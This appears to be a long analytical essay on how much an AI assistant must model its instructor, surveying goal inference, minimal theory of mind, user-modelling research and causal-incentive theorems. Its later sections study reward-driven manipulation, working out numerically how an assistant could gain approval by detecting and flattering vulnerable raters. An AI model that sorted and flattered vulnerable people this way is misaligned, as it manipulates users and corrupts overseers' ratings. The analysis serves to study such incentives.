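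Pollack's program can attribute to the asker a slightly altered version of its own beliefs. One of those beliefs is that the setting keeps out everyone except faculty and the system manager. Removing the exception for the system manager gives a false belief that would make the question sensible if the asker held it, and the program can reply that permissions don't apply to the system manager. Alternatively, the asker may know the rule but not Tom's job, in which case the useful reply is that Tom is the system manager. If the program represents the asker as believing that Tom is on the faculty, it has no basis for attributing a belief that would explain the plan. The program then can't make sense of the question, and it would do better to ask what the person means than to correct a mistake.

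Her demonstration system, SPIRIT, handled only a few such examples and assumed that its own knowledge was complete and correct. A thin system could also do quite well with this question, because the asker states the goal. It could check whether the proposed setting would keep Tom out, find that it wouldn't, and give both reasons, though the asker may already know one of them. SPIRIT itself had no way to judge which facts were relevant and always gave as full an answer as it could. But the thin system would have no way to tell a mistaken question from an incoherent one.

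The false belief matters more if the asker doesn't mention Tom and asks only how to set the permissions. A program that assumes the asker knows the rule and Tom's job will conclude that the purpose can't be to keep Tom out, because the setting wouldn't do that. DWIM made a similar mistake with the missing backups.

### An intention or only a goal

The mathematics of goal inference doesn't require g to be a mental state. In the maze experiment, g was the colour of a gem. Intentionalists could answer that g is used in the formula to explain why someone chose certain words, which is what an intention does. Harris describes intentions as goal-directed mental states with a special role in planning and causing actions. If any variable that plays this role in a model counts as an intention, then thin inference does model a mind, though a very simple one, and much of the disagreement is about terminology.

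The disagreement affects design when a system needs a separate variable for beliefs. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system. It watches a player search boxes for keys and infers both which gem the player wants and where the player thinks the keys are. If the player goes straight to the third box and finds it empty, the system infers that the player expected a key there. Its estimates correlated highly with people's ratings of sentences about the player's beliefs, while simplified versions of the model did not match those ratings. But the task was to judge claims about beliefs, so the result provides little evidence about how often a system needs to model beliefs to follow an instruction.

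Grice's definition also requires that the speaker want the listener to recognise her intention, which a bare goal does not. Suppose an assistant is summarising an email that includes the sentence "Forward this to everyone in the company". The sentence has a clear goal, and the user may share it, but she didn't use those words to get the assistant to forward anything. A designer could handle this with a rule that text inside documents is never an instruction, but the rule would fail if the user wrote "Do what Anna's email asks".

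### Public commitments

The philosopher Bart Geurts thinks communication is mainly a matter of taking on commitments, and only secondarily of revealing mental states. In Geurts's *Normative evolutionary pragmatics*, Fred tells Wilma that he'll do the dishes. She may infer that he intends to, but he has also become responsible for doing them, and responsibility is not a psychological state. According to Harris's summary, a commitment is a relation between two people and a proposition. If Fred has such a commitment to Wilma, she is entitled to act on the proposition and can hold him responsible if it proves false. He can be committed without realising it. An instruction commits the speaker to treating the listener's action as a goal, and Geurts argues that goals needn't be psychological, since people attribute them even to bacteria.

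On a commitment account, what the son was wrong about depends instead on what his mother had publicly committed herself to, which may differ from what she privately had in mind. If any reasonable person would have taken her remark as a request, she can't fairly blame him for acting on it.

In *Making Sense of Self Talk*, Geurts (2017) points out that if asking "What's the time?" is a way of informing someone that you want to know, there is no point in asking yourself. But people can make commitments to themselves and hold themselves to them. Geurts accepts that speech often carries information about mental states, and denies only that communication must fail when the listener doesn't grasp them.

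A second argument comes from Rakoczy and Behne (2019), who ask in *Commitment sharing as crucial step toward a developmentally plausible speech act theory* how young children could start to communicate if even simple conversation required them to reason about what others think about their own thoughts. Children under four talk fluently but consistently fail the standard verbal tests of false belief. Harris replies that non-verbal tests have found signs of mind-reading at much younger ages, and that the verbal tests may be hard for other reasons. One of the experiments he cites is the 2007 study that Kampis and colleagues later failed to replicate, which weakens his reply.

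Harris also objects that a commitment nobody knows about can't guide anyone's behaviour. He imagines two people who share a delusion about what one of them said and act on the false version. Their real commitment has no effect, which suggests that speakers care about commitments because of what people believe about them. He finds Geurts's notion of a goal unclear too. Bacteria have goals only in the sense that their activities have biological functions, and a new kind of hint has no history that could have given it a function. Harris thinks intentionalists can explain commitments anyway. If two people are baking a cake and one tells the other to cream the butter while secretly planning to do it himself, the speaker has sabotaged their shared plan, and the other can reasonably complain.

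For a system that follows instructions, the two accounts usually recommend the same action, because people mostly commit themselves to what they intend. They differ when someone makes a mistake. If an instructor asks for a table on Friday but means Thursday, she can't fairly complain when an assistant books Friday, because that is what she publicly asked for. She would still prefer an assistant that noticed the slip. A system that kept strictly to public requests would have left the Xerox programmer's files alone, but it would also have booked the table for the wrong day.

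## The view that a small model of what the instructor knows is enough

People who take the middle position think that, for most instructions, a system needs to keep track of some of what the instructor knows about the task but nothing else about the person. For example, to notice that someone who asked for a table on Friday meant Thursday, an assistant needs some idea of what she believes about her week, but it doesn't need to know how she votes or whether she is lonely.

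This view is right only if we can model part of a person's mind without the rest, and that part is enough to interpret what they ask for. Research on infants and animals has produced a detailed account of what a partial model could look like. The argument that a partial model is enough comes mostly from computer scientists who were designing advice-giving programs in the 1980s.

### Minimal theory of mind

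Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, ask what someone could represent to track other people's beliefs, within limits, without representing them as beliefs. They compare this to avoiding poison. A person with no notion of toxins can still avoid a lot of dangerous food by its smell, so she tracks toxicity by representing odour.

Their imaginary observer starts by linking people's movements to the outcomes those movements are for, much as in the teleological stance. She then learns to notice which objects each person encounters, meaning those that are close enough, well enough lit and not behind a barrier. She assumes that nobody can act on an object they haven't encountered. Encountering an object usually coincides with seeing it, but she can track encounters without understanding how things look to someone else or that looks can deceive.

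The next relation is registration. A person registers an object at a location if that is where they most recently encountered it. The registration becomes wrong if someone then moves the object. At first the observer assumes only that people with wrong registrations will fail to reach their goals. If she also assumes that people act as though objects were where they register them, she can predict what they will do instead, and registration can stand in for false belief.

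An experiment with chimpanzees shows what each relation adds. A low-ranking chimpanzee watched someone hide food, then had to decide whether to compete with a dominant one for it. The subordinate approached the food more often when the dominant had not seen it hidden, which encountering is enough to explain. The subordinate also approached more often when the dominant had seen the food hidden but had not seen it moved afterwards. Explaining this result requires registration, because the dominant had encountered the food. With the last assumption, the observer can also pass a standard false-belief task, because she expects someone who did not see the object moved to look in the old place.

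Butterfill and Apperly argue only that thinking this way would be enough, not that chimpanzees or infants actually do it. Doubts about particular infant experiments therefore do little to weaken their argument.

An office assistant could use the same scheme. Suppose an instructor writes, "Send the board the budget before Thursday. I can't face more questions from Martin." She last opened the spreadsheet on Monday, and on Tuesday her colleague Ravi changed the travel figures. Butterfill and Apperly allow registration to cover properties other than location, so the assistant could represent her as registering the budget with Monday's figures. It could then predict that she will quote those figures on Thursday, and tell her about the change.

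### Where registration runs out

An observer who tracks only registrations can't explain mistakes about identity. In Butterfill and Apperly's example, Mitch believes that Charly is in Baltimore. Charly is Samantha, but Mitch doesn't know that, so he may go on looking for Samantha elsewhere. The observer can't make sense of his search because registration is a relation to the person herself, like standing to her left, and anyone to the left of Charly is to the left of Samantha.

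Instructors make mistakes of this kind too. Someone might ask an assistant to delete the report on her desktop and keep the one in the shared folder, not realising that both icons open the same file. The assistant could see that it can't do both and ask her what she wants. But it couldn't represent her as thinking there were two files, which it would need to do to explain her mistake to her.

Registration has two more limits that affect cases already described. Butterfill and Apperly say it can't capture false beliefs that involve quantification (all, some or none of a group). The person who wanted to keep Tom out of a mail file may have had such a belief, namely that the setting excluded everyone except faculty. If the mistake was instead about Tom's job, an extended form of registration might cover it. Registrations also can't refer to things that never existed. The programmer at Xerox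 PARC could register backups that someone had since removed, but not backups that nobody had ever made.

Minimal theory of mind therefore shows that a middle position is possible, but it is too simple for some ordinary instructions. Zawidzki (2013), in a commentary on the paper, argues that someone interpreting behaviour need not be either a Skinnerian or a Cognitivist, and minimal theory of mind supports him. A limited instructor model, however, has to represent, for example, that the instructor believes there are two files or that a rule has no exceptions. A system that can do that has a general way of representing beliefs, which would work equally well for beliefs about politics or about the assistant. The model can then stay small only if its subject matter is restricted.

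### Modelling the user as a user

Karen Sparck Jones, a computer scientist at Cambridge, proposed such a restriction in *Realism about user modelling* (1989), disagreeing with colleagues who generally assumed that the more a program modelled its user, the better. She argued that a program should mostly confine itself to what she called decision properties, the facts about a person that bear on the decision the program exists to make. She called everything else about the person a non-decision property. Which facts are decision properties depends on the program's job. A political belief is one for a program that advises people how to vote, but not for a program that teaches arithmetic.

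She illustrates this with an imaginary program that works out social security benefits. A clerk types in information about an 89-year-old widow who uses a wheelchair. The widow's age and disability help determine the benefit, while her honesty and religion might only help the program phrase its questions or explain its decision. But the evidence for her honesty and religion is weak. The clerk reports that she gets a pension of 17 pounds and three pence, and that a priest sometimes gives her two pounds. Mentioning the three pence could be a sign of honesty, or only of a passion for accuracy.

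Decision properties are easier to establish because they are connected. A program that contains the benefit rules can use one fact to infer or check another. There are many non-decision properties and most are unrelated, so a program has little basis for seeking signs of religion rather than poor eyesight.

She also thought a program could often manage without the information. In another example, a customer asks a travel program whether he can get to Istanbul by train. He may want to save money, enjoy trains or dislike flying. If the program guesses the wrong reason, it will give an odd answer, and asking him may irritate him. She would have it list the trains, with their times and prices, and let him use what he knows about himself. If he says he doesn't want to travel on a Sunday, the program can tell him that the only train is on Sunday without first concluding that he is religious.

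Sparck Jones (1991), in *Tailoring output to the user*, took this further, arguing that the program should model the person "as, and only as, a user of the system". It can still attribute goals and false beliefs to the person, provided they fall within its task. Someone who asks how to delete a file may want to get rid of that file, free some space or clear out old versions, and the program should allow for all three. But a traveller's wish to visit a loved one by train is outside the program's task. She pointed out that shop assistants serve people well without asking why they want something. In the abstract of a 1988 version of the paper, she called more ambitious modelling "both dangerous and unnecessary".

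Sparck Jones's programs were all hypothetical, and she wrote the dialogues herself. Her point about weak evidence is also weaker now, because she assumed that a program would lack the general knowledge needed to connect one trait with another, and language models have been trained on a great deal of text about how people's traits go together. The claim that the extra modelling is unnecessary doesn't depend on that assumption, but it does depend on the program having a definite task, which a general assistant lacks. One person may ask it to send a budget in the morning and to help with a letter of condolence in the afternoon, and the second task is about that person's feelings. Sparck Jones's limit could still apply to each request separately, but nobody could list in advance the properties it allows.

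### What a tutor needs to know about a student

Designers of teaching programs had to model people, because a tutor needs to know what a student has and hasn't understood. *Preliminary Evaluation of a Negotiable Student Model in a Constraint-Based ITS* (Thomson and Mitrovic, 2010) summarises John Self's 1990 paper on how to bypass the problem of modelling students. Self regarded a complete and correct model of a student as intractable, but thought a useful one didn't have to be complete. He advised designers to avoid guessing, to diagnose only what the program could treat, and to empathise with the student.

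Thomson and Mitrovic's own program, which teaches database design, follows much of this advice. It displays a student's knowledge as eight bars, one for each area of the subject. A student who thinks a bar is too low can click on it and answer a question, and the program uses the answer to adjust its estimate. This improves the estimate without relying on her confidence or mood. People who tried the program found it useful and enjoyable, but the evaluation was preliminary and didn't measure whether they learned more.

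The advice about diagnosis also applies to an assistant, which has no reason to find out whether the instructor is lonely if nothing it could do depends on the answer. But the same rule allows more modelling as systems become more capable. A database tutor can do nothing about loneliness, but an assistant that can hold a conversation can at least respond to it. Self later wrote that people had come to question whether teaching programs needed student models at all, partly because reliable ones were difficult to build and partly because of a move towards teaching in which students construct their own understanding.

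### Five criteria

Researchers have long classified user models along several dimensions. *The Role of User Models in Cooperative Interactive Systems* (1989), for instance, sorts them by the kind of knowledge they contain and by several other characteristics. For an assistant, five criteria seem most useful: what the model is about, how much of the person it covers, how long it lasts, how many levels of one mind modelling another it includes, and what the system does with it. Applied strictly to the request to send the board the budget, these criteria give the following limits.

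| Criterion | Inside the limit | Outside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Content** | She last saw Monday's figures | She dreads Martin's questions |
| **Scope** | What she knows about this budget | How carefully she reads documents in general |
| **Persistence** | The assistant drops the information once the budget has gone out | The assistant keeps it in a profile of her |
| **Nesting** | She doesn't know about Ravi's changes | She thinks the assistant would have told her about any changes |
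| **Use** | Working out which version she means | Predicting which wording would get her to accept Ravi's version |

Scope comes from Sparck Jones, with a small extension. Strictly, she gave decision properties only to the person a decision is about, such as the widow, not to the clerk at the keyboard. Nesting comes from Butterfill and Apperly, who note that registrations can't be embedded in one another. But they were describing a simple form of mind-reading, not proposing a rule for designers.

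The other three and the combination of all five are a synthesis. Sparck Jones separated feelings from objective facts, but would have allowed a model to include either if the task required it. She let the application determine whether a model should outlast the session. She also distinguished using a model to reach the right decision from using it to make the decision acceptable, which is close to the distinction between reading a request and predicting a reaction. Arbital suggests another version of that distinction. A model of the user's wishes may be less likely to go wrong if the system uses it only to flag problems in plans it made by other means.

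Some of these limits are too strict as they stand. The remark about Martin expresses a feeling, but it also indicates that the instructor wants a budget that prompts fewer questions. An assistant could offer to add a note explaining the travel figures without representing her dread. A designer could therefore include a stated preference about the result in the model of the instructor and leave out the emotion behind it.

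Nested beliefs, such as what the instructor thinks the assistant knows, are harder to exclude. If she assumes the assistant would have mentioned any changes, she will take its silence to mean there were none. An assistant that can't represent this assumption may mislead her by saying nothing. The Rational Speech Acts model also has to represent how the speaker expects a listener to interpret her. A workable limit would probably allow one layer of nesting, covering what the instructor thinks the assistant knows about the task, and exclude what she thinks the assistant thinks of her.

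Use is hard to limit for a similar reason. To decide whether Ravi's changes are worth mentioning, the assistant has to estimate whether she would want to know, which is already a prediction about her reaction. The limit could allow this prediction but rule out those made to choose the most persuasive wording. Both kinds of prediction may use the same information about her, so they differ in what the assistant is trying to achieve.

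### An approved class of models

Arbital's behaviorist genie, which may use only an approved class of mind-models, shows how a designer might build such limits into a system. Minimal theory of mind would be an obvious model to approve, and a richer model of task beliefs could be another. Listing what is allowed means the designer doesn't have to foresee every dangerous model, but the list will probably leave out something harmless and useful, such as a way to represent two icons that the instructor takes for two files.

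The Arbital entry describes two broad designs. In one, the system detects when an ordinary problem becomes a problem about someone's mind and passes it to the approved models. In the other, people build the system from algorithms they already understand and shape it so that it never becomes good at modelling humans. They might also approve each new subject before the system starts to model it. That would take a lot of vigilance, particularly if the system had a new aspect of human life to model every second. Both designs assume that people can see what the system is modelling. Whether anyone can enforce such a limit on a language model is a separate technical problem.

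### Evidence that goes beyond the task

The main objection to the middle position is that a system may need to know a good deal else about someone to work out what they know about a task. Whether the instructor has seen Ravi's changes may depend on her habits (whether she usually reads notifications), her expertise (how well she understands spreadsheets) and her mood (whether she is too harassed today to read anything). Sparck Jones's own example illustrates the problem, because her imaginary program concludes from the clerk's jargon that he is experienced, and from the word "lavish" that he may be hostile to the widow.

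A defender of the middle position can reply that the assistant may use such evidence and then discard it. In symbols,

P(g | u, s, e) = Σₖ P(g | u, s, k) P(k | u, s, e)

where g, u and s are the goal, the utterance and the situation, as before, k is what she knows about the task, and e is the wider evidence about her. The sign Σₖ means that the system adds up the results for each possible value of k. The evidence affects only the last term, the probability that she knows. Suppose that she normally reads 80 per cent of notifications, but only 30 per cent on days when she is travelling. The assistant could work out that there is a 30 per cent chance that she has seen the changes, keep that number and delete the reason for it. A difference that large can change which reading is more probable.

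The formula is correct only if the evidence reveals nothing about her goal except through what she knows. That is sometimes false. If she is about to board a plane, she is less likely to have read Ravi's note, but she is also more likely to want the budget sent straight away. An assistant that kept only the 30 per cent would lose the information about urgency, and might delay the budget by asking a question she can't answer until she lands.

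Discarding the evidence also respects the limits on persistence and use, since it prevents the assistant from building up a profile and from using her mood for something else later. It doesn't respect a strict limit on content, because the assistant had to represent her mood to draw a conclusion from it. If her messages are still available, the assistant can draw the same conclusion again, so discarding the evidence would not satisfy someone who wants a system to be unable to model moods.

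Following Self's advice to avoid guessing can avoid some of this. The assistant can ask, "Have you seen Ravi's changes?" Her answer will usually settle what she knows, without any evidence about her habits or mood. But the question interrupts her, and Sparck Jones warned that people find too many questions oppressive. If nothing irreversible is at stake, the assistant can mention the changes and carry on, which helps her if she didn't know about them and takes only a few seconds of her time if she did.

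## The view that training will push a system past any such limit

Suppose the instructor rates the assistant every time it handles the board's budget, and its developer uses the ratings to train it. The developer wants the assistant to keep track of what she knows about the budget and nothing else about her. But her mood affects the rating. On a calm day she is glad that the assistant asked whether she had seen Ravi's changes, and on a bad day she marks it down for interrupting. An assistant that could recognise her mood and asked only on calm days would get higher ratings, so training would favour it.

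People who take the fourth view accept that a designer can set a limit between modelling the task and modelling the person. They doubt that a system will stay within it once its reward depends on someone's judgement, because predicting whatever influences that judgement then helps the system earn reward. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that language models trained on human approval probably have an incentive, unless something constrains them, to win raters' approval by any means, which could include manipulation. For example, language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, possibly because raters mistook the tone for accuracy.

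### The causes of a rating

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) offer a way to work out which variables matter to a system. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and the variables include the system's decision and its reward. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the system can observe that variable before deciding.

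In one possible diagram for the assistant, the instructor's purpose and her beliefs about the task affect how she words the instruction, and her vulnerabilities affect the tone and content of her other messages. The assistant observes the instruction and the other messages, then chooses an output. Her beliefs after reading the output depend on the output, her earlier beliefs and her vulnerabilities. Her rating is the reward, and depends on her purpose, the output and what she now believes about it.

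There is a response incentive on a variable if every optimal policy responds to it. A policy is a rule that gives a decision for each possible observation, and it responds to a variable if changing the variable would change the decision in at least some circumstances. The system needn't observe the variable directly. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school an applicant went to, and the school affects grades, so there is a response incentive on race even though it isn't an input to the program. Gender is an input, but there is no response incentive on it because it has no bearing on grades in the example.

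To test for a response incentive, Everitt and colleagues delete the arrow from an observation to the decision if that observation could not help the system predict the reward once it has its other observations. A response incentive on a variable is possible only if a chain of arrows still leads from that variable to the decision.

An instrumental control incentive concerns variables that the system can change. There is one on a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

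E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

where o is what the system observes, U is the reward and X_d is the value X would take under some other decision d. The left-hand side is the expected reward if the system keeps to its decision but X alone changes as though it had chosen d. For instance, imagine that the assistant sends the instructor a plain summary of the budget, but that she comes away with the beliefs a glowing summary would have given her. If her expected rating is different, there is a control incentive on her beliefs. In the diagram, this is possible only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the reward.

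Applying both tests to the assistant's diagram gives the following results.

| Variable | Response incentive possible? | Control incentive possible? |
|---|---|---|
| **Her purpose** | Yes, through the instruction | No, the output doesn't change it |
| **Her beliefs beforehand** | Yes, through the instruction | No, they come before the output |
| **Her vulnerabilities** | Yes, through her other messages | Only if the output can change them |
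| **Her beliefs after reading the output** | No, they come after the decision | Yes, they affect the rating |

A system can respond to a variable without representing it. DWIM responded to the programmer's false belief about his backups, because that belief affected what he typed, but DWIM had no model of what he believed. The incentives to respond to the instructor's purpose and her earlier beliefs are also harmless, since the assistant has to respond to both to do the task well. The worry is about her vulnerabilities and her later beliefs together, because knowing how easily flattery sways her would help the assistant choose the output that leaves her with the most favourable beliefs.

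Everitt and colleagues find a similar control incentive in a system that recommends posts to maximise clicks. The posts influence a user's opinions, which affect what she clicks on. A more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system could get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system has more opportunities to influence users when it maximises its reward over a longer time. A recommender might addict a user over many posts, though not with a single one. An assistant that talked to someone for months might likewise make her more dependent on it, which would create a control incentive on the vulnerability itself.

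Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a diagram shows which incentives are possible but not how strong they are. Carroll and colleagues add that it is often unclear which diagram is right, because a person's beliefs and preferences may not separate neatly into variables. We need numbers to find out how much a system could gain from knowing about a vulnerability.

### What a rare vulnerability is worth

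Suppose two per cent of raters are vulnerable to flattery and that raters give the following average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Vulnerable raters (2%) | Other raters (98%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Straight answer** | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| **Flattering answer** | 1.0 | 0.1 |

A system that can't tell the raters apart has to use one policy for everyone. It can also try to sort them, and flatter only the vulnerable ones. The average rewards are

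always straight: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790

always flattering: 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 1.0 = 0.118

perfect sorting: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 1.0 = 0.804

Perfect sorting therefore gains 0.014 over the best single policy, or about 1.7 per cent of the highest possible reward. Everitt and colleagues would say that the raters' vulnerability has value of information, meaning that a system could get more reward by observing it.

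No system will sort people perfectly. Let h be the hit rate, the share of vulnerable raters whom the system correctly flatters, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of other raters whom it flatters by mistake. Each hit gains 0.7 (1.0 instead of 0.3) and each false alarm loses 0.7 (0.1 instead of 0.8), so

gain = 0.02 × 0.7 × h − 0.98 × 0.7 × f

This is positive only if the false-alarm rate f is less than 0.02/0.98, or about two per cent, of the hit rate h. A detector that catches 90 per cent of vulnerable raters with a false-alarm rate of five per cent would lower the average reward from 0.790 to about 0.768. Out of 10,000 raters, the system would flatter 180 of the 200 who are vulnerable and 490 of the 9,800 who aren't. If the false-alarm rate were one per cent, the average reward would rise to about 0.796.

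Because flattering a vulnerable person gains as much as flattering anyone else loses, flattery is worthwhile only when the person is more likely than not to be vulnerable. The odds that a rater is vulnerable start at 1 to 49. Suppose a rater mentions that she lives alone, and that vulnerable raters mention this five times as often as others. The odds rise to 5 to 49, a probability of about nine per cent, and the straight answer is still much better. A second independent sign of the same strength raises the probability to about 34 per cent, and a third to about 72 per cent. To benefit from a rare vulnerability, a system has to combine several signs into a fairly precise model of the person.

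This makes the threat look more remote, since a rough model of people loses more than it gains. But a system could start with the most obvious cases. If it recognised only a tenth of the vulnerable raters and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others, it would gain about 0.0007, and it could gain more as it learned subtler signs. The system would also need much less precision if the weakness were common. If 20 per cent of raters were vulnerable, perfect sorting would gain 0.14, and sorting would produce a net gain whenever the false-alarm rate was below a quarter of the hit rate.

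### What robust agents must learn

The calculation shows that a model of people can be useful, but not that a successful system must have one. Researchers have long suspected that some requirement of this kind exists. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) is often said to prove that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that it proves only that some optimal regulator responds to the system's state in a fixed way, which could be trivial. They offer a more precise theorem in its place.

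In their setup, an agent makes a decision in an environment of variables that cause one another. Someone then changes the environment, for example by fixing a variable at a new value or adding noise to it, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent has to choose a good policy for the new conditions without further training. Its regret is how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible.

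Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has no regret under any mixture of such changes, its policies determine the complete causal model of everything upstream of the reward. That includes which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, even for variables the agent never observes. The result holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as a case where a variable changes how much the reward fluctuates but not its average. If the agent has some regret, its policies determine an approximate model, and when the regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it.

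The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent knows the ratings for straight and flattering answers but has no information about individual raters. An experimenter tells it that each rater comes from the usual population with probability q and is otherwise certain to be vulnerable. When q is close to 1 the agent should give straight answers, and when q is close to 0 it should flatter. The best answer changes when half the raters are vulnerable. This happens at q = 0.5/0.98, or about 0.510, if two per cent of the usual population is vulnerable, and at about 0.556 if ten per cent is. The experimenter can therefore use the value of q at which the agent switches to calculate the share of vulnerable people that its choices imply. The experimenter can then repeat the test after making everyone in the usual population lonely. If the switching point moves, loneliness is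 a cause of vulnerability, and the experimenter can then look for the causes of loneliness.

Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To keep making good decisions without experimenting on the patients, she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. An assistant might move from an office where everyone reads notifications to one where nobody does. If instructors' beliefs are among the causes of its reward, it can keep earning high ratings after any such change only if its policy contains information about what leads people to believe things and how their beliefs affect the rating. The same is true of their moods and vulnerabilities, because the theorem covers every cause of the reward. Sparck Jones's restriction to facts that bear on the program's decision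 wouldn't exclude them, because once the rating is the reward, an instructor's loneliness bears on that decision as much as knowledge of the budget does.

They also prove a converse, that an agent with the causal model can find good policies for any other reward that depends on the same variables. A system that acquired a model of people to please raters could therefore use it for other aims.

### How far the theorem applies

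Richens and Everitt assume that no single policy is best in every version of the environment. The rater example satisfies this assumption, since flattery becomes the best policy when enough raters are vulnerable. Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the reward by changing the environment. That holds in the example, where an answer doesn't change how vulnerable a rater is, but it fails in the full diagram, where the output changes the rater's beliefs, which in turn change the rating. The original theorem therefore leaves out the path that matters most for manipulation.

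*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment. An earlier workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), gives an algorithm that recovers the causal model from such an agent's choices. Whoever runs it must already know how the agent's decision affects the variables it acts on directly. For the assistant, those variables would include what the instructor believes after reading the output. The algorithm could identify what else affects her rating, but someone would have to specify how outputs change her beliefs.

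Another limitation matters more for rare vulnerabilities. The policies of an agent with some regret may not reveal weak causal relations. Suppose the agent facing the mixed population of raters has a regret of up to 0.02. It can then switch to flattery slightly too early or too late, so its choices could imply any share of vulnerable people from zero to nearly five per cent. It could do almost as well as possible under every change the experimenter made without its choices showing that the usual population contained any vulnerable people.

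The theorem also applies only to agents that can cope with changes to every variable in their environment, and ordinary training tests agents on far fewer. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes will still learn some causal knowledge, but less.

*Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the phrase "world model" in the paper's title is misleading because the theorem concerns only behaviour. An outsider can reconstruct a causal model by questioning the agent, but the agent may have no internal model that it consults when deciding. Similarly, economists can work out a utility function from a person's consistent bets without supposing that she calculates with one. The post also objects that the agent learns of each change directly, which no real agent does. Richens and Everitt reply that known changes are easier to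 handle, so an agent that has to detect changes needs all the knowledge required to handle known ones.

The objection about behaviour matters to anyone who hopes to enforce a limit by inspecting what a system represents. A system might treat lonely people differently from others, just as it would if it modelled their loneliness, yet contain nothing an inspector would recognise as such a model. Whether it contains one may matter little to the people it treats this way.

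### Single answers and long conversations

Whether a system needs a model may also depend on how far ahead it has to plan. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that pursue goals with many steps. If an agent succeeds often enough at a sufficiently wide range of these goals, its policy determines a model of how the environment responds to its actions, and the model becomes more accurate as the goals get longer. But an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes needn't have learned such a model. An assistant rated separately on each answer is close to this case. The argument for a model of the instructor is stronger if the assistant is rated at the end of a month's work.

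Even over long tasks, the theorem guarantees little about rare events. Suppose that a person gives in to a kind of pressure two per cent of the time, and that an agent can manage goals of up to 100 steps with at most ten per cent more failures than the best possible agent. The agent's implied estimate of that probability could then be wrong by up to 2.1 percentage points, so the agent may not have distinguished it from zero. The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment, but an agent can never observe someone's beliefs.

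*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) removes that last assumption and requires good performance only on average. One of its theorems covers pairs of histories that end with the same observation but require opposite predictions. In a conversation, the same final question could come from a curious teenager or from someone in distress. If an agent's memory merges such histories, it must get some of the predictions wrong. The minimum loss is roughly how often merged pairs come up multiplied by how much is at stake. If merged pairs make up two per cent of cases, and the outcome has at least a 90 per cent chance in one history and at most a ten per cent chance in the other, the agent loses at least 0.9 per cent of the achievable reward on average.

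The gain of 0.014 from sorting raters is the same sort of quantity. Any system that earns more than 0.790 from the raters must treat vulnerable ones differently at least some of the time, while a system that earns less might not. Nayebi also stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions its tasks never test. The theorems therefore support the fourth view to the extent that training tests how a system handles different people and rewards it enough for getting this right.

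### How strong the pressure is

A system may never learn to exploit an available gain. Carroll and colleagues list several possible reasons, including too little data or training, low capacity, and a system that settles on a policy that no small change would improve. A gain of 0.014 is also hard to detect in noisy ratings. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.4, a developer comparing the average scores of two versions would need about 6,500 ratings of each for the difference to equal twice its standard error. But training doesn't rely only on overall averages. A vulnerable rater scores the flattering answer 0.7 higher than the straight one, which is a strong signal even if it occurs in only one conversation in 50, and a widely used assistant could receive it many thousands of times.

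The system may also find easier ways to raise its ratings. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences and then replace human raters, come to favour surface features such as length, bullet points and a confident tone. If a confident tone raised everyone's rating by 0.02, it would increase ratings more than perfect knowledge of who was vulnerable, and the system wouldn't need to model anyone. Such features probably explain much of what approval can reward. The incentive to sort people would remain, because a system that already sounded confident could still gain 0.014 by flattering the vulnerable ones. Surface cues might also reveal something about the person. A system that flattered everyone who wrote late at night would be responding to loneliness, but by the earlier calculation such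 a crude rule would usually reduce its reward.

The incentive to model the individual also depends on who gives the rating. It is strongest when the person giving the instructions also rates the response, as when an assistant learns from its own users' feedback. When a paid rater judges someone else's conversation, the messages contain plenty of evidence about the person who wrote them but almost none about the rater. The system could learn what pleases raters in general, but it would have little basis for telling them apart.

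The pressure should disappear if the reward depends only on the result of the task. Suppose an assistant is rewarded when a program passes a set of tests. The instructor's beliefs after reading the output no longer affect the reward, so the assistant has no control incentive on them. Her loneliness doesn't help predict whether the tests will pass, so the assistant has no response incentive on it either. It still has a reason to respond to her purpose and to any mistake in her instruction, which is all that a limited instructor model was meant to cover. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) notes, about incentives that designers try to build into personal assistants, that an incentive has no effect on what an agent does if it never enters the agent's decision problem, however anyone describes it.

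This is probably the best reply to the fourth view, but it applies to only some of what people ask for. Nobody has a test for a good letter of condolence, for example. Even in programming, the result may depend on the instructor's beliefs. If the assistant needs her permission to change the code, her beliefs affect whether she agrees, and so whether the tests pass. The diagram again contains a path from the output through her beliefs to the reward, and knowing what would persuade her becomes useful. Developers can also reintroduce ratings by training several versions of a model on test results and releasing the one users like best. Carroll and colleagues suspect a similar effect in recommender systems, where repeated retraining and tuning could favour whatever most increases the company's profits, even if no single round of training rewards manipulation.

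## Whether the goal can be identified when the instructor may be mistaken

All four views share the assumption that a system can find the goal if it has the right evidence, whether that is only the instruction and its setting or also something about the person. But when an instructor may be mistaken, the same words can fit opposite goals, and the goal a system infers depends on its assumptions about how she chose them.

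### The swapped folders

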